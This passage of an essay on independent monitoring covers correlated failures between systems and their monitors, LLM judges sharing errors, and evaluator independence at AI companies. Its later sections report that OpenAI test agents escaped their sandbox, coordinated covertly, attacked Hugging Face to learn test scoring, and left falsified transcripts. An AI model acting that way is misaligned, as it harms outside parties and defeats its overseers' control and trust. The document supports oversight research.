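
In general, let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that the detector fails in case *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the chance that the monitor does. If their failures are independent within each case, the chance that both fail is the average of θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*) over all cases:

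P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates. The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), measures how far the cases that are difficult for one part are also difficult for the other. In the warehouse, the product contributes 0.5 misses a day and the covariance contributes 6.1. The calculation treats misses as independent within each group. This is probably optimistic, because some hard encounters will be harder than others for both networks.

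Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the basic result for programs that different people write from one specification. They defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so independently written programs should not be expected to fail independently.

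Littlewood and Miller extended this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs that teams develop by different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so a covariance replaces the variance in the model. The covariance can be smaller than the variance, or even negative, which means that using different methods can reduce the chance of joint failure. A designer can use the extended model to compare monitors for the warehouse.

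| Monitor | Misses, easy | Misses, hard | Average | Missed by both, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1% | 81% | 5% | 6.6 |
| Improved in easy encounters only | 0% | 81% | 4% | 6.6 |
| Mediocre everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Best in hard encounters | 5.2% | 1.2% | 5% | 0.2 |

Improving the original monitor in easy encounters achieves almost nothing. The mediocre monitor is four times worse on average but leaves far fewer of the detector's misses unnoticed, because its errors are independent of the detector's. A buyer who compared only average miss rates would reject it first. The last monitor's misses have negative covariance with the detector's, so it leaves fewer misses unnoticed than independence would predict. A laser scanner could come close to this in deep shadow, since it supplies its own light.

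Adding programs to a majority vote can raise the failure rate, because a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer on inputs that most programs get wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of programmers would write a program that fails on a certain 1 per cent of inputs, and nobody's program would fail on the rest. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, one program fails on 0.60 per cent of inputs on average, a majority of three on 0.65 per cent and a majority of five on 0.68 per cent.

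### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism picks the majority's answer. In the 1980s, engineers were already using pairs of programs in the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways, and some advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

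Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

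The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one version would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs. A California version that failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall also failed on all of these, so it would have caught none of the Virginia version's failures if used as its monitor.

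About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more versions. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer considered only one of these cases. Two of the affected versions failed 231 and 37 times because of it, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification was clear on this point, but the programmers had made the same mistake in geometry.

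Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had examined a casual process that included too little testing. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with requirements for diversity and rules for communication and isolation between teams. The UCLA group had used six programming languages in its own experiment. It removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

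Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the UCLA group had compared faults when it should have compared failures. Different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment in which John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part. It used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and its results again contradicted independence.

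The reply is partisan, but Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument about independence. A stricter process may well reduce the number of shared faults, but its advocates needed to measure coinciding failures to show that it did. The critics had a stronger case against the experiment's definition of failure. It counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. A system that can stop safely could treat such disagreement as a warning. This does not help the warehouse's monitor, which only decides whether a person is present. If the monitor and the detector are both wrong, they give the same answer.

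In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version of the program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, and a majority of three versions failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once. Using several versions greatly reduced failures, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that diversity is useless. But multiplying the failure rates would have overstated the benefit about fortyfold.

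Cost was once a major obstacle to N-version programming. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author as well as a specification.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

The covariance is hard to estimate because hard cases are rare and difficult to list in advance. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating it when the observer is very simple. They set out the argument in the 2009 report and published it in a journal in 2012. The argument grew out of the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The second protection system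 was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

They call a part perfect if it would never fail, however long it was in use. An assessor can't be certain that a simple monitor is perfect, but can estimate the probability *p*_B that it is not. If the system itself fails in a proportion *p*_A of cases, then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

A system failure can go undetected only if the monitor is imperfect. The argument pessimistically assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the system does. Whether the monitor is perfect is a fact about its program and does not change from case to case. A system failure suggests that the case is hard, but a perfect monitor handles hard cases too, so the failure is not evidence about whether this monitor is perfect. We can therefore multiply the probability that the system fails by the probability that the monitor is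 imperfect, without a covariance term.

The result holds only under strict conditions.

- A single failure, in testing or in use, disproves perfection and ends the claim.
- The monitor must be simple enough for engineers to prove its program correct or analyse it almost as thoroughly.
- Doubts that affect both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared processor, need a term of their own.

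If *C* is the probability of such a shared fault, the bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a well-designed protection system could support values of 1 in 100,000 for *C* and 1 in 1,000 for each of the other two. The total is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and *C* makes up roughly nine-tenths of it. Reducing each of the other two values tenfold would cut their product to 1 in 100 million but leave the total at about 1 in 100,000. Assessors of British nuclear plants do not accept a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that claims of much higher reliability deserve scepticism if they depend on a very small *C*.

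Even a formal proof does not establish that a program is perfect, because it shows only that the program meets a written specification, which may itself be wrong. When researchers ran automated checks on specifications written in Z, a mathematical notation, they found flaws in most of them, including some from industry. Littlewood and Rushby advise testing a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and looking for counterexamples to statements that should not.

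The argument does not help with the warehouse's learned monitor. The monitor misses 5 per cent of people, so it is certainly imperfect, *p*_B is 1, and the bound is the detector's own ten misses a day. The argument suits the distance check that brakes when the laser scanner finds something too close much better, because the check's program is a short calculation and a comparison, and engineers can examine every step.

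If the probability that this program is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, multiplying it by the detector's ten daily misses gives an average of 0.01 unnoticed misses a day. This is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and does not mean that the fleet will have one unnoticed miss every 100 days. Most likely the program is perfect and no misses go unnoticed, but there is a small chance that it fails on all ten each day.

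The shared term could easily be larger. If the camera and the scanner both miss a worker in one encounter in 10,000, for instance because the worker is lying in a shadow below the scanner's beam, that adds one unnoticed miss a day, 100 times as many as the product gives. More work on proving the program correct would not reduce these misses, so the owner would do better to add a lower beam.

A monitor can be programmed perfectly and still enforce a bad rule. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument screens went blank. A monitor had received readings of the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees a second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates impossible and treated them as evidence of a faulty data line, so the monitor triggered an automatic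 reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its specification required. They argue that an assessor should estimate how often such a rule gives the right answer in the real world, because it makes no sense to call the rule perfect.

### When one language model checks another

A language model that reads the dispatcher's messages is too complex for its owner to claim that it is perfect, so the owner has to account for the covariance between its failures and those of the system it checks. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and may tend to fail on the same questions.

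Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. A plain count of agreements would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would match on 82 per cent by chance. An established score, called error consistency, corrects for this:

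κ = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) ÷ (1 − matches expected by chance)

If the two models actually match on 91 per cent of questions, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues refined the score to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each answer.

They then tested whether models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Earlier researchers had found that judges favour their own answers, so some public rankings left the judge out of the comparison. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without being given the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

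All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in the test marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, with 51 per cent against 41.

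Part of the overall correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was mostly weaker for larger judges. This is still enough to make a judge from the same family a poor choice. All these models are now old, and better judges might be less biased. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so using more capable models may not solve the problem.

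Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between those with the same developer or base architecture. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so any good model may be more likely to choose them. That would explain some of the agreement without any shared training, but shared errors are a problem for an owner who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, whatever their cause.

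The theory of difficult inputs may explain why better models might fail together more often. As models improve, they stop making mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions that are hard for all of them. If this is right, using a more capable checker will reduce errors overall but may make the remaining ones harder to catch.

For the warehouse dispatcher, a checker from another developer is probably better than a second copy of the same model, but it may still make the same errors. The checker should also get its evidence separately. If both models read yesterday's map, both will treat an aisle that has since closed as open, even if they were trained differently. A program that compares each command with the manager's current list of closures avoids both problems, but only for rules that someone can write down.

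### Measuring dependence

The chance that the system and its monitor both fail equals the system's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on those failures, so an owner can calculate it without listing every shared cause or estimating the covariance directly. The owner can measure the miss rate in four steps.

1. Collect real failures of the system from a source that depends on neither the system nor the monitor.
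2. Look up the monitor's verdict on each failure, or replay the recorded inputs through the monitor's current version.
3. Divide the number of failures the monitor missed by the total number of failures.
4. Compare the result with the monitor's miss rate over all encounters with people.

If the two parts fail independently, the monitor's miss rate should be about the same overall as for the cases the detector missed. In the warehouse example, the monitor misses 5 per cent of people overall but 66 per cent of those the detector missed. The detector misses ten people a day, so 6.6 are missed by both.

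When evaluating a monitor, it matters most how the failures were found. If staff learn about misses only from the monitor's warnings, the monitor will appear to catch every one. If they search for moments when the laser scanner disagrees with the camera, a monitor that uses the scanner will look far better than it is. Having reviewers watch random clips is better, but the clips come from the vehicle's camera, so reviewers cannot see anyone it failed to capture. A ceiling camera or reports from workers could identify some of those people.

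A general similarity score can hide shared failures because it also counts cases in which the system works, and these don't matter when judging a monitor. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, the score that Goel and colleagues use is the same as error consistency. The warehouse's detector and monitor would score only 0.02, which looks like near-perfect independence. The score is this low because the monitor misses 500 people a day, nearly all of whom the detector finds, and these disagreements far outnumber the few cases in which both fail.

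A small sample can expose a bad monitor. If a monitor missed 5 per cent of failures on average, it would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of missing three or more out of ten. If it missed 13 out of 20, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate was between about 41 and 85 per cent.

Showing that a monitor is good takes much more evidence. If the monitor caught all 20 of the detector's failures, the owner could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 14 per cent of such failures. The monitor would have to catch 59 in a row to lower that limit to 5 per cent. Random review finds about one detector miss per 1,000 encounters, so at 30 seconds per encounter, collecting 59 misses would take about 490 hours, not counting the time spent finding the encounters. Testers can add planted ("seeded") failures to the sample, but these may be easier to catch than real ones.

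The owner should also group the failures that the monitor missed according to lighting, clothing, location and software version. If most happened in deep shadow, the likely shared cause is the camera, and a different kind of sensor would help more than a better network.

The measurement has to be repeated after every update to the detector or the monitor. Suppose a retrained detector no longer misses anyone in easy encounters but is no better in hard ones. Its misses fall from 10 a day to 8.1, while the number that the monitor also misses stays at about 6.6. The monitor's miss rate on the detector's failures therefore rises from 66 to 81 per cent, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

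## Who should run the observer and what access it needs

Someone has to measure how many of the detector's failures the monitor misses. In the warehouse, the vehicle supplier could do this most cheaply, because it already has the software and the engineers who understand it. But the supplier also wants to sell more vehicles, and a monitor that misses 81 per cent of the detector's failures would not help sales. Even if one of its engineers honestly reported that figure, nobody might act on it.

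An observer needs organisational independence as well as technical independence. This means that the people who build or sell the system do not control the observer's staff, budget or reporting line. Without organisational independence, a manager can suppress a correct finding.

### Independence in two engineering standards

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the people who check the system did not help to develop it and form their own view of the problem it should solve. A team can meet this requirement and still share a faulty sensor with the system, because the requirement covers only people. Managerial independence means that the team belongs to a separate organisation, decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means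 that the developers do not control the team's budget, so they cannot stop an inquiry by cutting its funding.

A team can have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose outside engineers test the warehouse vehicles with their own pictures and dummies, but the supplier chooses the aisles and decides each month whether to renew their contract. The engineers are technically independent, but the supplier can keep them out of the dark aisle or replace them.

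The standard describes several ways to organise the work. In the strongest, called classical, the team has all three kinds of independence. In the weakest, called embedded, the checkers come from the developer's organisation, work beside the developers and mainly confirm that the developers follow procedures. AI companies now use "embedded" for outside evaluators who work within the company, an arrangement that is meant to be much stronger.

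IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets how independent a system's assessors must be according to the danger. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours.

| Safety level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
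|---|---|
| 1 | A separate person |
| 2 | A separate person, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

If the warehouse fleet's emergency braking only just met level 1, it could fail dangerously three or four times in the fleet's 365,000 vehicle-hours a year, which is too often around people. At level 2, the limit is about one failure every three years. A conventional design at that level would need only a separate person to assess it, but a learned network is new and complex, so the owner should use at least a separate department. The standard applies this scale of independence to people who assess a design, but it seems just as sensible for those who observe the system later.

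### Distance and knowledge

A safety engineer who works beside the developers may know that they rushed last month's retraining and that one aisle always causes trouble, but her manager can move her to other work. An outside inspector doesn't take orders from that manager, but may need weeks to understand the software and may never learn about the problem with the aisle.

The Tempe crash shows both weaknesses. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at their own recordings, and the NTSB arrived only after a death. The agency gains inside knowledge by letting manufacturers join an investigation as "parties", who supply technical expertise while the agency's own staff write the analysis. It can also compel people to hand over evidence.

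A warehouse owner can't issue subpoenas, but could have an internal engineer check the monitor every week and an outside firm repeat part of the work twice a year. The engineer should be able to contact the firm directly, without needing permission from the manager whose system she is criticising.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

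The Michigan researchers measured the model's area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers found a value of 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

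Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but it could not have raised the area under the curve above 0.63, because that measure does not depend on the threshold. Retraining on local patients might have helped, and Epic began to recommend this in 2022. Some of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic developed the model using billing codes and the researchers used clinical criteria. The clinical criteria matter more for treating patients.

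The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic but knew their own hospital well. They had the patients' records and the version of the model their hospital ran. They also decided which hospital stays to include, and Epic could not stop them from publishing.

### What access an observer needs

An observer needs the raw records, because a summary can be accurate and still omit failures. The vehicle supplier might report that its vehicles slowed for 99.9 per cent of the people they detected, but that figure would exclude everyone the vehicles failed to detect. Kapusta and colleagues also want testers and operators to be able to see which data and analyses support each claim about a system.

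The observer also has to examine the version in use, because a supplier might provide a newer network for testing, or the same network with a more cautious threshold. The observer can take a copy from a vehicle on the floor and compare fingerprints of its software and settings with those of the test version. This is impossible with a rented language model, so the observer should at least test it through an ordinary customer's connection, without telling the supplier which requests are tests.

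How the sample is chosen matters even if every record in it is genuine. A random review of 3,000 encounters has only a 5 per cent chance of finding no misses by the warehouse network. But the network misses only one person in 5,000 in easy encounters, so if the supplier selects 3,000 of those, the chance rises to 55 per cent. The supplier could do this without being dishonest, for example by sending clips from the brightest aisle because they are the clearest.

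Freedom to publish prevents a similar selection among results. If the supplier commissions five separate random reviews of this network, the chance that at least one finds no misses is more than one in five. A supplier that could keep the other four secret would then have a clean report to show customers. The contract could require the supplier to announce each review before it starts and to let the reviewer publish whatever it finds. The reviewer can still delay publishing details that would help an attacker. Security researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly.

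### Rights to the software and its data

Customers often lack this access because they never bought it. Porter and colleagues report that the military programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. The programmes also refused to let testers attach instruments, to protect their algorithms. Testers therefore couldn't see how a design worked, even when its developers could follow it step by step.

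Porter and colleagues argue that the government should have rights to decision software and the data it produces because testers who have a model of how a system decides can predict where it will fail. For example, if testers learn that a driverless car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, they can predict that it will fail on gravel without testing it there. They can get such a model by reading the design or by observing many inputs and outputs, but the programmes' refusals had blocked both methods. Nobody can test every situation, so without a model, Porter and colleagues see no alternative to accepting an unknown risk, which they expect would kill soldiers.

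They admit that developers have good commercial reasons to resist and that the Department of Defense has historically failed to overcome this resistance. They offer no plan for doing so. A buyer's best chance is probably before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. The warehouse owner could make the purchase conditional on the right to record what passes between the vehicle's components, replay stored pictures through the network and show the results to an outside assessor.

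Developers refuse observers access mainly for reasons of secrecy and security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. These concerns are real, and every outsider with access could leak information. But they are better reasons to limit what an observer publishes than what it sees. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion, giving evaluators deep access and asking them to publish evidence and conclusions that the company could not safely publish in full itself.

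Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. The Indian Express quotes her in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, an article on the most detailed outside review so far of an AI company's failure.

### Two reports on one incident

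In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI released its own technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

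| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data come from 7 July or later |
| Staff response to earlier warnings | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| Plans to prevent a repeat | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| Agents' messages and reasoning | Brief account | Detailed analysis |

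OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

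OpenAI first gave the investigators two days in its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only there. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the system through which the agents exchanged messages. The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000.

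They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They also concluded that the test had contributed to the behavior, because many of its tasks could not be completed in the permitted way.

The return visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI had provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out agents that did something else. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that had used the message system. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any observer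 who cannot choose the whole sample should try a similar check. Cotra told the newspaper that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind roughly 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. Some transcripts had missing or falsified parts, and they could not rule out subtler changes they had missed.

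They also had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often accepted an agent's account of its own behaviour without question. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this risk.

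According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recommended that access for serious incidents include running the models and analysing their training data, but it was given neither kind of access in this case.

### What only OpenAI's account covers

OpenAI's report contains the more awkward facts about the company. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It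 did not detect the later suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the only account of why its staff let the run continue in June comes from OpenAI itself. The company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the company's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the outside review had covered only a small part of the events. He thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

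OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators limited the effect of this by agreeing on wording to mark where OpenAI removed something, and by stating at the top of the report that no other removal was important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it.

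Under the definitions in IEEE 1012, the investigators had technical independence except for their use of OpenAI's model. They had little managerial independence, because OpenAI had to agree to the questions and could control the time, data and text. They took no fee, which protected them from one kind of financial pressure, but they still depended on OpenAI for computing and for access to any future incident. They acknowledge in a footnote that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". These limits don't make their findings wrong, and they published several that embarrassed OpenAI. Their report is good evidence about the week they studied, but very weak evidence about how OpenAI managed the risk before and after it.

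An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

### When several developers use the same tester

Even an independent evaluator can become a common cause of failure if the whole industry relies on it. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, has also tested Anthropic's models for hacking ability.

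A contractor that tests models for several developers gains experience that no single developer could provide, and its results for different models are easier to compare. But if its simulated networks omit a certain kind of weakness, none of its clients will learn whether their models can exploit it. If the contractor wrongly believes that a test environment is sealed off from the internet, the mistake could affect several developers at once.

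Suppose each evaluation has a 5 per cent chance of missing a danger that three developers' models share. If three contractors worked independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 1 in 8,000. If one contractor used the same test for all three models, the chance of missing it in every model could be as high as 1 in 20. Real contractors read the same research and copy each other's methods, so the true benefit of using three would be smaller.

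Irregular's clients therefore share a possible cause of failure, and so do METR's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Developers can keep a good evaluator, but they should pay a second one to repeat some of the tests with its own tools and scenarios.

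### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late and cover too little. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own controls. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this conclusion. The Hugging Face incident still supports the conclusion, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

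In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk.

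On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. METR is a better choice on financial grounds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

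On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies models' internal states, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

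Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their limited access falls short of what Altman promised. He seems to be right, because an employee who notices something odd in another project can ask about it, while METR's first assessment covers only one run.

Apollo's publication terms are stronger than those for the Hugging Face review. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. A significant restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded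 Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This gives readers a clear result, but the evaluator should also be free to investigate problems that the developer made no claim about.

Interviews help only if employees feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A contract for embedded evaluators should therefore state what employees may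 tell them and protect employees who share that information.

### The White House accord and California's bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

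| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | What the observer sees | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic says reporting standards are unsettled |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Access similar to an employee's | The public |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Model versions, training and test records, and monitoring data from one large run | OpenAI, with the terms for wider disclosure depending on its agreement with METR |
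| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open | Left open |

In all four cases, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator and can decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it isn't paid.

Two California bills introduced in 2025, neither of which became law that year, would give the state some control over who does this work. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would report each year to the Attorney General and the legislature. Certification would be voluntary. Developers would seek it, and presumably pay for it, because a certificate would help them defend against lawsuits over injuries or damage. They would therefore have a reason to accept an examination, but also to look for the most lenient examiner. The main protection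 against that would be the Attorney General's power to withdraw approval.

AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also create a public list of auditors and a way to report misconduct. The company being audited would still normally choose and pay its auditor. Registration could exclude auditors with a bad record, but it would not give a good auditor the raw data, the deployed version or a free choice of samples. A law could separate payment from appointment by charging developers a fee and letting a public body use the money to hire evaluators.

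## Testing the observer and acting on its alarms

An evaluation of the warehouse fleet should include the monitor, no matter who pays for the evaluation. A monitor that has never raised an alarm may be checking a flawless system, or it may be broken. Testers can find out which only by giving it known failures. They can replay failures from the recorder, inject faults into the system's sensors or software, or slip known failures into the monitor's normal work.

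### Replay, injection and seeding

The cheapest way to test the monitor is to replay a recording of a real miss, such as the man behind the cardboard, and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. This works only if the recorder saved the monitor's inputs as well as the detector's. If it saved the camera's pictures but not the laser scanner's readings, engineers cannot replay the event for a monitor that relies on the scanner.

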